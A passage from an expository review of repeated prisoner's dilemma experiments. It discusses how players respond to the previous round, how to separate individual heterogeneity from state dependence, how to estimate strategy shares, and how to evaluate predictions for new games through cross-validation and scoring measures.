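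The evidence that CD and DC lead to the same cooperation rate is weaker. In 13 of 17 treatments, Breitmoser found no significant difference at the 1% level. All four exceptions come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, and he suspects that something about its participants was unusual. Sample size could also explain them, since four of the seven treatments with more than 2,500 choices show a difference and none of the ten smaller ones do. The estimated rate is higher after DC than after CD in 16 of the 17 treatments, and the average difference across all 17 is eight percentage points. These estimates come from regressions that allow some people to be more cooperative than others in general. In plain averages of each person's rates, the direction of the difference varies between treatments.

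In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) repeated the comparison with 12 experiments, eight of which were not in the original analysis. They compared CD with DC separately in each half of the sessions, and only one of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In the pooled second halves, however, people cooperated 32.7% of the time after CD and 37.6% after DC, so experienced players seem to reciprocate a little. Equal rates are still a good approximation, but assuming them saves only one coefficient, which is little benefit for a model fitted to this much data.

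Breitmoser also offered a theoretical explanation. Semi-grim strategies can form an equilibrium when δ is at or above the risk-dominance threshold. In such an equilibrium, each player mixes cooperation and defection so that the other does equally well by choosing either, whatever happened in the last round. A higher δ makes future cooperation more valuable, so in the equilibrium Breitmoser singles out, players must cooperate less often after CC to preserve this balance. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the predicted rate after CC falls from 94% at δ = 0.75 to 87% at δ = 0.9. Across two experiments with equivalent payoffs, the actual rate rose from 81% to 96%. People also show the semi-grim pattern in games where it is not an equilibrium. Semi-grim play is therefore safer to treat as a description of average behaviour than as a consequence of the theory, and the averages do not show whether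 individuals randomise or follow different fixed rules.

### Does the game still matter after round 1?

If people respond to the previous round in the same way in every game, a model needs the payoffs and δ only for predicting round 1. Fudenberg and Karreskog build their learning model on this assumption. In their online appendix, they split the data roughly in half, at ΔRD = 0.133.

| Situation | ΔRD up to 0.133 | ΔRD above 0.133 | Ratio of the odds |
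|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 32.2% | 70.4% | 5.0 |
| After CC | 95.0% | 97.1% | 1.8 |
| After CD | 28.1% | 32.7% | 1.2 |
| After DC | 32.7% | 33.7% | 1.0 |
| After DD | 3.9% | 7.4% | 2.0 |

First-round cooperation differs by 38 percentage points between the two groups. After any given outcome, the difference is less than five points.

Even so, cooperation in later rounds differs greatly between the groups, because their first rounds have different outcomes. In the less favourable games, 15% of round-2 choices followed CC, compared with 51% in the more favourable ones. If people in both groups responded to first-round outcomes at the same pooled rates of 96.6%, 30.6%, 33.2% and 5.2%, second-round cooperation would be 28% in the less favourable games and 62% in the others. The actual figures were 26% and 62%, so nearly all of the gap in round 2 can arise without any difference in how people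 respond.

Fudenberg and Karreskog used linear regressions to predict the 167,468 choices made after round 1. The outcome of the previous round alone accounted for 68.6% of the variation in choices (R² = 0.686). Adding ΔRD, the round number, the supergame number and their interactions raised R² only to 0.688. Those added predictors gave an R² of 0.142 without the previous outcome.

The effect of the first round also lasts through the rest of the supergame. On average, participants cooperated in 91% of the remaining rounds if both players had cooperated in round 1, 27% if one had defected and 7% if both had. These first-round outcomes explain 58.2% of the variation in a participant's average cooperation over those later rounds. Adding g, l, δ and ΔRD raises the figure to 58.6%.

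Fudenberg and Karreskog also tested predictions of individual choices on held-out players. They started from a version of their model in which only first-round behaviour varies with the game. Letting responses in later rounds vary with ΔRD as well reduced the average prediction loss from 0.321 to 0.319. The loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choices players made. The held-out players came from treatments that were also in the fitting data, so this did not test predictions for new games.

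### Where the game does make a difference

R² is an insensitive test of whether responses vary between games, because it measures how well a model explains single choices. A rise in cooperation after DD from 3.9% to 7.4% hardly affects R², since most people defect after DD in either case, but it doubles the odds of cooperating. If the two players choose independently, the chance that at least one of them cooperates after DD rises from 8% to 14% per round. Mutual cooperation also lasts longer in the favourable games. At the rates in the table, it would break down after about 10 rounds on average in the less favourable games and after 17 or 18 in the others. Most supergames end sooner than that, but at δ = 0.95, where the expected length is 20 rounds, the difference could noticeably change average cooperation.

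Breitmoser found a clearer effect of the game by fitting logistic curves to cooperation after each outcome, with ΔRD as the predictor. The coefficients were 2.16 after CC, 0.38 after CD or DC, and 1.83 after DD, all statistically significant. On these curves, as ΔRD rises from −0.3 to 0.4, cooperation rises from 82% to 96% after CC, from 29% to 34% after CD or DC, and from 4% to 13% after DD. The chance that at least one of the two players cooperates in round 1 rises much more over the same range, from 11% to 95%, with a coefficient of 7.24.

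Backhaus and Breitmoser reached a similar result using expected earnings instead of ΔRD. For each treatment and each previous outcome, they calculated how much more a player would earn by cooperating than by defecting if everyone then behaved like the average participant. In the second halves of sessions, a logistic curve based on this difference had a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of R² for logistic models) of 0.77 in round 1 and between 0.08 and 0.14 in later rounds. The curve had to pass through 50% where cooperating and defecting earn the same, so it could not fit a rate that is high or low everywhere. The low values therefore show that incentives explain later choices poorly, but a smaller effect like the one in Breitmoser's curves is still possible.

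All these comparisons are also limited because experimenters assign people to games, but players reach CC or DD through their own choices. Fudenberg and Karreskog warn that this may cause selection effects. In the less favourable games, only 18% of later choices follow CC, compared with 50% in the more favourable ones. People who reach CC in an unfavourable game are probably unusually willing to cooperate, so a typical participant in the same position might cooperate less than 95% of the time. Those who reach DD in a favourable game may be unusually determined to defect. Both kinds of selection would make responses look more alike across games than they really are.

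This does little harm for some predictions. If a new experiment lets people choose freely from the start, the same kinds of people will probably end up at each outcome, and the observed rates may carry over reasonably well. It would be riskier to use those rates to predict the effect of a rule that forces everybody to cooperate in round 1, because the rule would put people at CC who would never have reached it themselves.

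### Is one round of memory enough?

Two players with two actions each can produce four outcomes in one round, 16 sequences of outcomes in two rounds and 64 in three. A saturated model has a coefficient for each sequence, so each added round of memory multiplies the number of coefficients by four. Longer memory also leaves more early rounds without a full history. At δ = 0.5, only a quarter of supergames reach a third round, the first in which a model can use a two-round memory.

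In games where players see each other's choices without error, the previous round provides most of the information that helps predict a player's next choice. Breitmoser added the outcomes of two rounds ago to regressions for 17 treatments. No two-round sequence was significant in more than five treatments, whereas each of the four outcomes of the last round was significant in at least 15. Fudenberg and Karreskog used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can find complicated patterns that were not specified in advance. The trees predicted 90.8% of held-out players' choices correctly using one round of history and 90.9% using three. Guessing that people would repeat their last action was right 84.6% of the time.

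Still, the last outcome does not fully predict cooperation. In games with ΔRD above 0.133, people cooperated 15.1% of the time after DD in round 2, but only 6.8% after DD in later rounds. Repeated defection may convince people that their partner will not change, which would be a form of longer memory. Or the pairs still at DD in later rounds may be mainly people who would defect anyway. Adding an indicator for round 2 would let a model reproduce the difference whichever explanation is right.

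Memory of earlier rounds matters more when choices can be carried out wrongly. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran repeated games with δ = 7/8 in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players learned when their own choice had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's final action, not the intended one. A single defection is then weak evidence of bad intentions, so it makes sense to wait for another before retaliating. For example, if a partner means to cooperate 95% of the time and the computer reverses one choice in eight, 73% of the partner's defections are accidents.

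In the games most favourable to cooperation, many participants kept cooperating in the next round after their partner defected for the first time following unbroken mutual cooperation. Without errors, 42% of them did so, compared with 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression on both players' actions from the previous two rounds. The table shows the coefficient on the partner's action two rounds earlier.

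| Error rate | Coefficient | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 (not significant) | 1.5 |
| 1/16 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| 1/8 | 1.01 | 2.7 |

The estimate without errors comes from only 48 participants, so it does not exclude a moderate effect. The estimates with errors could also be misleading if people differ, because older actions are evidence of what kind of player someone is and can therefore help predict a choice even if nobody remembers more than one round. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore controlled for how often each person cooperated overall and in first rounds. They also simulated groups of players with one-round memories, and their regression showed a false effect of the older action no more often than expected by chance.

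In estimates of which strategies people used, about two-thirds of participants in games with errors appeared to follow strategies with longer memories, compared with about a quarter in games without errors. The second figure probably overstates how much a model needs older rounds, because it includes people who play Grim, a strategy that in principle depends on every past defection. Without errors, a Grim player cooperates after CC and defects after everything else, so the last round is enough to predict the player's next move.

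## Separating responses to history from differences between players

People who have just cooperated are much more likely to cooperate in the next round than people who have just defected. This may be because the last round affects what a person does next, or only because some people tend to cooperate more than others, whatever happened in the last round. Cooperation rates pooled over all participants mix the two. A model that doesn't separate them can fit existing data well and still predict poorly in a game with a different mix of players.

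### The likelihood of a sequence of choices

To fit a model by maximum likelihood, a researcher needs the probability that the model gives to everything a participant did. Let yₜ be 1 if the player cooperates in round t and 0 otherwise, and let pₜ be the model's probability of cooperation, given the game and its history so far. The likelihood of the whole sequence is

L = p₁^y₁(1 − p₁)^(1 − y₁) × p₂^y₂(1 − p₂)^(1 − y₂) × …

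The exponents make each round's factor pₜ if the player cooperated and 1 − pₜ if the player defected. Suppose a player cooperates in round 1 and defects in rounds 2 and 3, while the partner always defects. The pooled cooperation rates are 47.1% in round 1, 30.6% after CD and 5.2% after DD, so the likelihood is 0.471 × 0.694 × 0.948 = 0.31.

Products of thousands of probabilities are too small for a computer to handle, so software adds up their logarithms instead:

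log L = Σ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

The fitting algorithm adjusts the coefficients step by step until no small change raises the total log-likelihood. At that point, Σ(yₜ − pₜ)xₜ = 0 for every predictor x. If x is an indicator for CC, the model therefore predicts exactly as many cooperative choices after CC as people made. This is why a saturated model reproduces all four observed cooperation rates.

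Multiplying the probabilities is valid even when people respond to the past, as long as each pₜ accounts for everything in the past that helps predict the choice. Older choices can help reveal what kind of player someone is, and a model that includes only the last round leaves out this information. Partners also react to each other, and because everyone in a session draws partners from the same pool, a few cooperative players can affect all the others.

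### What clustered standard errors repair

Textbook standard errors treat every choice as independent. Suppose half the players in a population cooperate with probability 0.9 in every round and half with probability 0.1, regardless of what has happened earlier. If 100 people drawn from this population make 20 choices each, the true standard error of the average cooperation rate is 3.6 times the textbook one, and the 2,000 choices measure that rate only about as precisely as 152 independent choices would.

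Clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a group but assume independence between groups, so observations that are correlated with one another need to be in the same group. Clustering by person, for example, ignores the correlation between partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette cluster their first-round regressions by paper, which allows for correlation within sessions and correlation due to shared instructions, procedures and software. This leaves only 15 clusters, and with so few, clustered standard errors tend to understate the uncertainty.

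Clustering the standard errors makes the margins of error more accurate but does not change the coefficients, so it does not correct a coefficient that measures the wrong thing.

### Fixed tendencies that look like reactions

Suppose half the players in a population cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Nine out of ten cooperative choices then come from the cooperative half, so the cooperation rate after a player's own cooperation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After the player's own defection it is 18%. A logistic regression on the player's last action would give a coefficient of 3.03, which means the odds of cooperating are about 21 times as high after cooperation as after defection. The last action actually has no effect, and more data would only make the false estimate more precise. Economists call a real effect of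 past choices "state dependence" and stable differences between people "heterogeneity".

Experimenters usually assign partners at random, but a partner's last action can still reveal the player's type, because partners react to what the player does. Suppose each of the unresponsive players meets someone who plays tit-for-tat. From round 3 onwards, the partner's last action is a copy of what the player did two rounds ago. The unresponsive players will then cooperate 89% of the time after CC, 50% after CD or DC, and 11% after DD, which is a semi-grim pattern even though none of them responds to history.

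Dal Bó and Fréchette have two objections to inferring strategies from a regression of this round's action on the last round's outcome. First, as just described, the regression does not fully account for how the partner's action in round t − 1 depends on the player's own action in round t − 2. Second, it rules out strategies that depend on earlier rounds. Such a regression can still predict the next choice well among similar people in similar games.

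### Random effects and the problem of the first choice

A random-effects model gives each person a term of their own:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁Own + b₂Other + uᵢ

The value of uᵢ is the same in all of person i's choices and usually follows a normal distribution across people. Nobody observes uᵢ, so the likelihood of a person's choices is an average over its possible values:

Lᵢ = ∫ (likelihood of person i's choices if uᵢ = u) × f(u) du

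Here f is the distribution of u, and software estimates its spread together with the coefficients. In the invented population, u takes only the values 2.2 and −2.2. With enough choices per person, fitting a model that allows for this can show that b₁ is zero, because a cooperative player cooperates as often after defecting as after cooperating.

Predictions for new people have to average over u too. If a new game raised everyone's log-odds of cooperating by 1, the invented population would cooperate 60% of the time. Setting u to zero, as if everyone were average, would predict 73%.

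Combining random effects with lagged actions creates a further difficulty, which econometricians call the initial-conditions problem. The first choice in the data has no predecessor, so the simplest approach takes it as given and starts the likelihood at the second choice. This assumes that u has the same distribution among people who began by cooperating as among people who began by defecting. But in the invented population, 90% of those who began by cooperating are cooperative types, compared with 10% of those who began by defecting. The lag coefficient picks up part of this difference, so its estimate is too large.

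Correlated random effects address it by letting the average of u depend on the first choice:

uᵢ = a₀ + a₁yᵢ₁ + eᵢ

The leftover term eᵢ is necessary because one choice doesn't fully reveal a person's type. Even among invented players who began by cooperating, the cooperation rate is 89% after a later cooperation and 50% after a later defection.

Dal Bó and Fréchette used this method in a probit model of 45,991 first-round choices. The lagged predictors come from the previous supergame, usually played with a different partner. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had opened with cooperation, and six points more likely if the previous supergame had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. The participant's own first choice of the session had the largest effect of the three, with those who had cooperated then 29 points more likely to cooperate later.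 Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest treating this choice as a measure of the person's "type". However, the regression has no term for the participant's own opening move in the previous supergame, so it cannot separate a stable type from a habit that builds up over the session.

A forecaster can't easily find out people's types in advance. The survey found no robust evidence that risk attitudes, economics training, altruism, gender, intelligence or patience systematically affects cooperation when it can be an equilibrium. If nobody has played the game yet, there are also no first choices to infer types from, so the forecaster has to assume a distribution of types.

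A single random effect u also captures only some of the differences between people, because it shifts a person's log-odds of cooperating by the same amount after every outcome. Grim and tit-for-tat players both cooperate after CC, but after DC a tit-for-tat player cooperates and a Grim player defects, a difference that no value of u can represent.

### Estimating the shares of strategies

Strategy-frequency estimation, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in their 2011 paper, allows people to differ in their whole way of responding. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each person sticks to one of them but makes mistakes with probability ε. If mᵢₖ of person i's choices agree with strategy k and nᵢₖ do not, the likelihood of that person's choices is

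Lᵢ = Σₖ ρₖ(1 − ε)^mᵢₖ ε^nᵢₖ

where ρₖ is the share of people who use strategy k. Maximum likelihood finds the shares and the error rate, usually with a procedure called the EM algorithm. Starting from a guess, the algorithm works out how probable each strategy is for each person, recalculates the shares and the error rate from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

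Suppose ε is 0.05 and a person has made 20 choices, of which 19 agree with Grim and 14 with Always Defect. The choices are 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, times as probable under Grim as under Always Defect. Strategies that rarely disagree are much harder to separate. If two players cooperate throughout a supergame, either could be using Always Cooperate, Grim or tit-for-tat. The method combines all of a person's supergames, so a few in which the partner defects can reveal which strategy the person used in the others.

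Mixture models also guard against finding differences between players that do not exist. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, and grouped them by their share of heads. A standard clustering procedure found at least three kinds of coin in every simulation, typically with heads probabilities of about 15%, 50% and 85%. A mixture model, which accounts for how little evidence four tosses provide, correctly found only one kind.

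The survey gives the following estimates for the six treatments of the 2011 experiment. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in round 1 and then copies the partner.

| R | δ | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always Cooperate | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 91% | 0% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 76% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 66% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
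| 48 | 0.50 | 49% | 0% | 24% | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 11% | 4% | 21% | 8% | 0% | 56% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0% | 2% | 55% | 0% | 2% | 41% |

The rows run from the least to the most favourable game by ΔRD, and the share of Always Defect falls steadily from 91% to zero. Always Defect, Grim and tit-for-tat together made up a majority in 15 of 17 treatments from several papers.

The split among cooperative strategies is less predictable. In a later experiment with the same parameters as the last row, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to state their strategies. Grim was the choice of 35%, and tit-for-tat of 30%. The two strategies behave identically until somebody defects, so choices from a very cooperative game reveal little about which one people use. Shares can also change for reasons unrelated to payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applied the method to people whose opponent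 was an AI system. When the two sides could communicate only before play, 55.6% of the people used Grim. When they could communicate repeatedly, Grim's share was 43 percentage points lower and 40.1% always cooperated.

All these results depend on which candidate strategies are listed. Dal Bó and Fréchette warn that if the list omits a popular strategy, the most similar one listed will receive most of its share.

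### Pure strategies or mixed rules?

Each of the five named strategies is pure, meaning it fixes the action after every history, and any departure counts as a mistake. Breitmoser instead concluded that most cooperative participants randomise according to a semi-grim rule. The two approaches can lead to very different conclusions from the same data, as Romero and Rosokha (2023) show in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. For one treatment of the 2011 experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55% of participants played tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90% played semi-grim.

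Dal Bó and Fréchette replied to Breitmoser by counting how often the five pure strategies fit people's choices without any mistakes. After the fourth supergame, 84% of play in supergames longer than one round fit at least one of the five, as did 79% in those longer than two.

Short supergames are a weak test of whether players follow one of the five strategies. In a two-round supergame, a player departs from all five only by defecting after CC or cooperating after DD, and semi-grim players rarely do either. If everybody followed a single semi-grim rule with the pooled rates from the 161 sessions, about 98% of two-round sequences and 87% of three-round sequences would still match one of the five strategies perfectly. Longer supergames are a harder test, and the five strategies fit a majority of those too, but long runs of mutual cooperation or mutual defection are consistent with both accounts.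 Backhaus and Breitmoser add that a person can be counted as playing Grim in one supergame and Always Defect in the next, so the perfect fit exists only in hindsight.

Backhaus and Breitmoser's own test covers 12 experiments with 32 treatments and deliberately favours pure strategies. For each treatment, they represented pure strategies by the best of 27 models, chosen after seeing the results and with no penalty for the selection. Some of these models let people switch strategies between supergames. They compared the chosen models with a single alternative that had the same form in every treatment, with one group that always defects and two groups with unrestricted memory-1 rules. The alternative scored 24,202 against 24,919 in the first halves of sessions and 20,410 against 22,070 in the second halves, on a measure where lower is better and extra parameters count against a model. Pure strategies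 did significantly better only in the data of Blonski and colleagues.

Pure strategies do a poor job of explaining choices after CD. Of the five, only Always Cooperate cooperates after CD, and hardly anyone seems to use it. Yet among 448 people who faced CD at least five times in the second half of a session, only 141 had a cooperation rate significantly different from 50%. This is good evidence against the simplest pure strategies, but it doesn't prove that people randomise. Someone who switches between fixed strategies, or who forgives a first defection and punishes a second, could also cooperate after CD some of the time.

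Backhaus and Breitmoser simplified their mixture as far as the data allowed, which left three types. Defectors almost always defect. Cautious and strong cooperators differ only in round 1, when cautious cooperators cooperate 20% to 50% of the time and strong cooperators do so over 90% of the time in most treatments. After round 1, both follow the same semi-grim rule. Backhaus and Breitmoser also matched each participant with the best-fitting strategy on a list. With only pure strategies on the list, Grim or tit-for-tat fit 43% of participants best. When they added a cautious and a strong semi-grim rule, that share dropped to 13%, and one of the two new rules fit 61% best.

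Romero and Rosokha asked participants directly for their strategies. In their main treatment, 124 people at Purdue University entered a probability of cooperating in round 1 and after each of the four outcomes, and a computer then played these rules for them. Most of the rules involved some randomness, but none was semi-grim. The most common mixed rules leaned towards tit-for-tat, with more cooperation after DC than after CD. About 30% of participants entered exactly tit-for-tat, Grim or Always Defect, and another 25% came close. Participants moved towards these three rules as they gained experience.

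Romero and Rosokha then tried to recover the rules from the choices those rules had produced. When they used Breitmoser's list of candidate strategies, the method identified semi-grim as one of the most popular, although nobody had used it. It also classified people who randomised as pure players when the list contained only pure strategies. The results on both sides of the dispute could therefore reflect which strategies each side chose to include as candidates.

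Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that committing to a rule for 20 supergames differs from choosing round by round because it spreads the risk over many games and favours strategies that are hard to exploit. The average cooperation rate after CD was 35% when participants chose for themselves and 17% under the rules they entered, while the other three rates changed by at most eight points. They also simulated groups of 50 people who played pure strategies in the proportions reported by the survey. Their procedure mistook these groups for semi-grim players less than 2% of the time. However, Romero and Rosokha are concerned about people who use strategies outside the candidate list, and the simulations included no such players.

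Most cooperative players probably respond to one-sided defections in a way that no simple pure strategy captures. The evidence that each of them follows a semi-grim rule is weaker, because a mix of players with different noisy rules can produce the same averages.

### When the mix of types changes

Backhaus and Breitmoser's most useful finding for predicting behaviour in new games is that the shares of the three types depend on ΔRD. As ΔRD rises, there are fewer defectors and more cooperators, and more of the cooperators are strong rather than cautious. A logistic curve in ΔRD had a pseudo-R² of 0.66 for the share of strong cooperators and 0.31 for the share of both kinds of cooperators together. The types' rules had little connection with ΔRD, except for the strong cooperators' behaviour in round 1. But in the second halves of sessions, a model with the same rules in all treatments fitted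 significantly worse than one with separate rules for each treatment, so experienced players do adapt their rules, in ways that ΔRD does not predict.

An earlier version of the paper, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, offers a possible reason for this stability. In its model, cooperative players consider only the current round, and they value its four possible outcomes according to the payoffs and their dislike of inequality. Changing δ therefore need not change how people respond to the last outcome. The model fits the 12 experiments well, but it was estimated on the same data.

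A single pooled lag coefficient will not carry over to a new game if each type behaves as before but the shares of the types change. Suppose that 80% of the invented population, instead of half, cooperate with probability 0.9 in the new game. The cooperation rate after a player's own defection is then 35%, whereas a model fitted to the old game predicts 18%. The coefficient on the player's last action falls from 3.03 to 2.61, and it would be zero if everyone were of the cooperative type.

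Something similar may explain why cooperation after DD was 3.9% in Fudenberg and Karreskog's less favourable games but 7.4% in the others. Suppose that in every game, defectors never cooperate after DD and cooperators do so 10% of the time. These rates would arise if cooperators made 39% of the choices after DD in the less favourable games and 74% in the others.

A model can allow for this by keeping each type's rule fixed and letting the shares depend on the game, for example with

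log-odds of being a cooperator = c₀ + c₁ΔRD

and a second equation of the same form for the split between cautious and strong cooperators. To predict cooperation in a new game, a researcher would calculate the shares, simulate matches between the types and average the results.

The simpler pooled regression may still predict average cooperation well enough in games similar to those in the data, since pooled responses to the last round varied little between those games. It is riskier for games with a much higher or lower ΔRD, where the mix of types could differ from any in the data. Using the equations for each type's share in those games would also mean extrapolating.

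## What counts as predicting a new game

A model can predict one choice at a time, given what the players have done so far, or it can predict a whole experiment from the rules alone. The second task is much harder, and a good score on the first is weak evidence of success at it. A score's meaning also depends on which data the researcher held out, how they measured the errors, and how well a trivial forecast would have done.

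### One choice or the whole path

Nay and Vorobeychik ran both tests on the same 30 games, holding out each game in turn and fitting their model to the other 29. In the next-action test, the model's inputs included both players' real choices in the previous round. In the whole-path test, they supplied only the rules of the held-out game. Simulated players made the first-round choices, which became the history for round 2, and so on.

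For each choice, a simulated player cooperates if a random number between 0 and 1 is below the predicted probability of cooperation. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of people will cooperate in the first round of a new game, but 60% do. Suppose also that the model is exactly right about later rounds, where people cooperate at the pooled rates from the 161 sessions (about 97% after CC, just under a third after CD or DC, and 5% after DD).

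Take one simulated pair whose random numbers in round 1 are 0.35 and 0.48. With a probability of 60% both players cooperate, but with 40% only the first does. If the next two numbers are 0.50 and 0.70, the first version of the pair cooperates again in round 2, while in the second version both players defect. Averaging over all possible pairs gives these cooperation rates:

| Round | Actual | Predicted |
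|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 29% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% |

The gap shrinks by less than a tenth per round, and about half of it remains in round 10. A next-action test would reveal an error only in round 1, because from round 2 onwards it uses the real history instead of the wrong one. In Nay and Vorobeychik's simulations, with the rules set to their average values, 18% of later choices were cooperative when everybody defected in round 1, and 68% when everybody cooperated.

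Next-action tests are useful for studying how people respond to each other, but they can't help someone who has to choose the rules before anyone has played, because their predictions need data from the new game. Even whole-path tests sometimes use information that a forecaster wouldn't have. Fudenberg and Karreskog simulate each session with the actual supergame lengths, which are unknown in advance unless the experimenter draws them beforehand.

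### What to hold out

Both pairs of researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into parts called folds, fit the model to all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every fold. The table lists what a fold can contain, roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Held out | What the fitting data still contain | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | Other choices by the same person, even in the same supergame | The model can fill gaps in familiar data |
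| People | Their partners and the rest of their session | Its predictions carry over to new people in familiar groups |
| Sessions | Other sessions of the same game | They carry over to new groups |
| Treatments | Similar games, often from the same experiment | It can interpolate between known games |
| Regions of parameter space | Only games that are more or less favourable to cooperation | It can extrapolate |
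| Laboratories or papers | Nothing from the same researchers | Its success does not depend on one team's procedures |

The last two rows could belong in the opposite order, because a familiar game in a new laboratory may well be easier to predict than an extreme game in a familiar laboratory.

Randomly splitting individual choices is the weakest test because neighbouring choices are alike. If a pair cooperates for ten rounds and round 6 is in the test fold, rounds 5 and 7 are probably in the fitting data. Fudenberg and Karreskog held out people when they predicted next actions, but they held out whole sessions in their main tests. Their 161 sessions cover only 28 treatments, so for a held-out session, the fitting data usually include several others of the same game. For a harder test, they sorted the treatments into five groups by the two thresholds and ΔRD, and predicted each group from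 the other four.

Nay and Vorobeychik held out one game at a time, which is closer to predicting a new game. However, 28 of their 30 games come from experiments that contributed at least one other game, so the fitting data nearly always include people who received similar instructions from the same researchers. Neither team's main tests hold out all the games from a paper at once.

Held-out games can also influence the form of a model, even though they aren't used to estimate its coefficients, and no way of splitting the data prevents this. Researchers use ΔRD as a predictor partly because it worked in earlier analyses of many of the same experiments. Only experiments run after researchers have settled on a model avoid this problem entirely.

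### Five ways to score a prediction

Accuracy is the share of choices for which the model gave the actual action a probability above one half. Forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore count the same towards accuracy, but they give different log-likelihoods. The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example with four choices.

| Actual choice | Model A: probability of cooperating | Model B: probability of cooperating |
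|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Model A predicts three of the four choices correctly and model B predicts two, but B has the better log-likelihood (−2.04, against −3.15 for A). Model A gave the single defection a probability of only 5%, and that error outweighs its three correct predictions. For both of model B's errors, the predicted probability was close to 50%.

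The same thing happened in Fudenberg and Karreskog's next-action tests. The rule that people repeat their last action was right 84.6% of the time and had a prediction loss (the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed) of 0.429. A model with one probability of cooperation for round 1 and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round was right only 79.7% of the time, yet its loss was lower, at 0.389. Based on the pooled cooperation rates, this model would be right about 90% of the time after round 1, against 86% for the repetition rule. In round 1 it gives everyone a probability of about 47%, so it predicts that everyone will defect and is right only 53% of the time. These first-round errors greatly reduce its accuracy but have less effect on its loss, because a forecast of 47% is close to even.

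Log-likelihood is a better guide than accuracy for simulations, because simulated players' choices are drawn from the predicted probabilities. Changing every predicted 55% to 95% would leave accuracy unchanged but produce very different paths of play.

Whole-path tests usually compare predicted and actual cooperation rates. The natural measure is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the two. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the rates, so an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of ten percentage points.

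Correlation measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the actual rates. If three games have cooperation rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, predictions of 10%, 15% and 20% have a perfect correlation of 1, even though their RMSE is 47 percentage points. A correlation across rounds can also be high just because there are few rounds. Two of Nay and Vorobeychik's games lasted only two rounds, and the correlation over two rounds is always 1 or −1 if the predicted and actual rates both change. It was 1 in both games, which shows only that the model predicted the direction of change correctly.

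A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the choices with a predicted probability of 30% turn out to be cooperative. A calibrated model can still be useless. For example, predicting the overall cooperation rate of 44% for every choice in the 161 sessions is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one situation from another. In new games, there is a real risk of the opposite failure, where a model ranks situations correctly but predicts too much cooperation in all of them.

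### Baselines, and a correlation that means nothing

The simplest baseline is a constant, usually the average cooperation rate in the fitting data. For predicting next actions, "repeat the last action" is a much harder baseline to beat, because people are so consistent. It can't be used to predict whole paths, because there is no last action at the start.

A model can look better than it is when it is compared with a weak baseline. When Fudenberg and Karreskog went from testing on held-out sessions to testing on held-out regions, the MSE of a straight line in ΔRD rose from 0.0189 to 0.0255. Its improvement over the constant still rose from 63% to 71%, because the constant's MSE rose from 0.0517 to 0.0885. The constant did badly because the average of four groups of games is a poor forecast for a fifth group at one end of the scale. In this case the line's MSE is more informative than its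 percentage improvement.

Nay and Vorobeychik's baseline was the average cooperation rate in the fitting games. Its predictions had a correlation of −0.724 with the actual averages of the held-out games, which looks as if the baseline were systematically wrong about people. In fact, leaving games out one at a time produces a negative correlation by arithmetic. Suppose there are n games with cooperation rates y₁, …, yₙ and mean μ. The equally weighted average of all games except game j is

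mⱼ = (nμ − yⱼ)/(n − 1) = nμ/(n − 1) − yⱼ/(n − 1)

The first term is the same for every game, so the prediction is a linear function of yⱼ with a negative slope. Its correlation with yⱼ is exactly −1 unless all the games have the same rate. The correlation is negative because removing a game with an above-average cooperation rate lowers the average of the remaining games. With rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, for example, the predictions are 65%, 50% and 35%.

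Nay and Vorobeychik's figure probably differs from −1 because games with more choices had more weight in their average. Whatever the reason, a strongly negative baseline correlation is not evidence about cooperation, and beating it doesn't show that a model predicts well.

This problem barely affects the baseline's RMSE, which is therefore the fairer number to compare with a model's. The error yⱼ − mⱼ equals n/(n − 1) times yⱼ − μ, so with thirty games each error is only about 3% larger than if the average had included the held-out game. For the thirty rates that Nay and Vorobeychik list, the equally weighted baseline has an RMSE of 0.200, close to the 0.203 they report for their own baseline.

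The artefact can also affect real models. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, generated random data in which nothing could predict the outcome. They scored models by the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, which should be 50% for guessing. A logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients averaged 23%. Such penalties pull predictions towards the average of the fitting data, and leaving out a case shifts that average away from the case's outcome. Holding out more cases at a time weakens the effect, and so does choosing the fitting data so that their average stays the same across folds. A cooperation model with little predictive power could therefore show a negative leave-one-out correlation.

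### How much error is unavoidable

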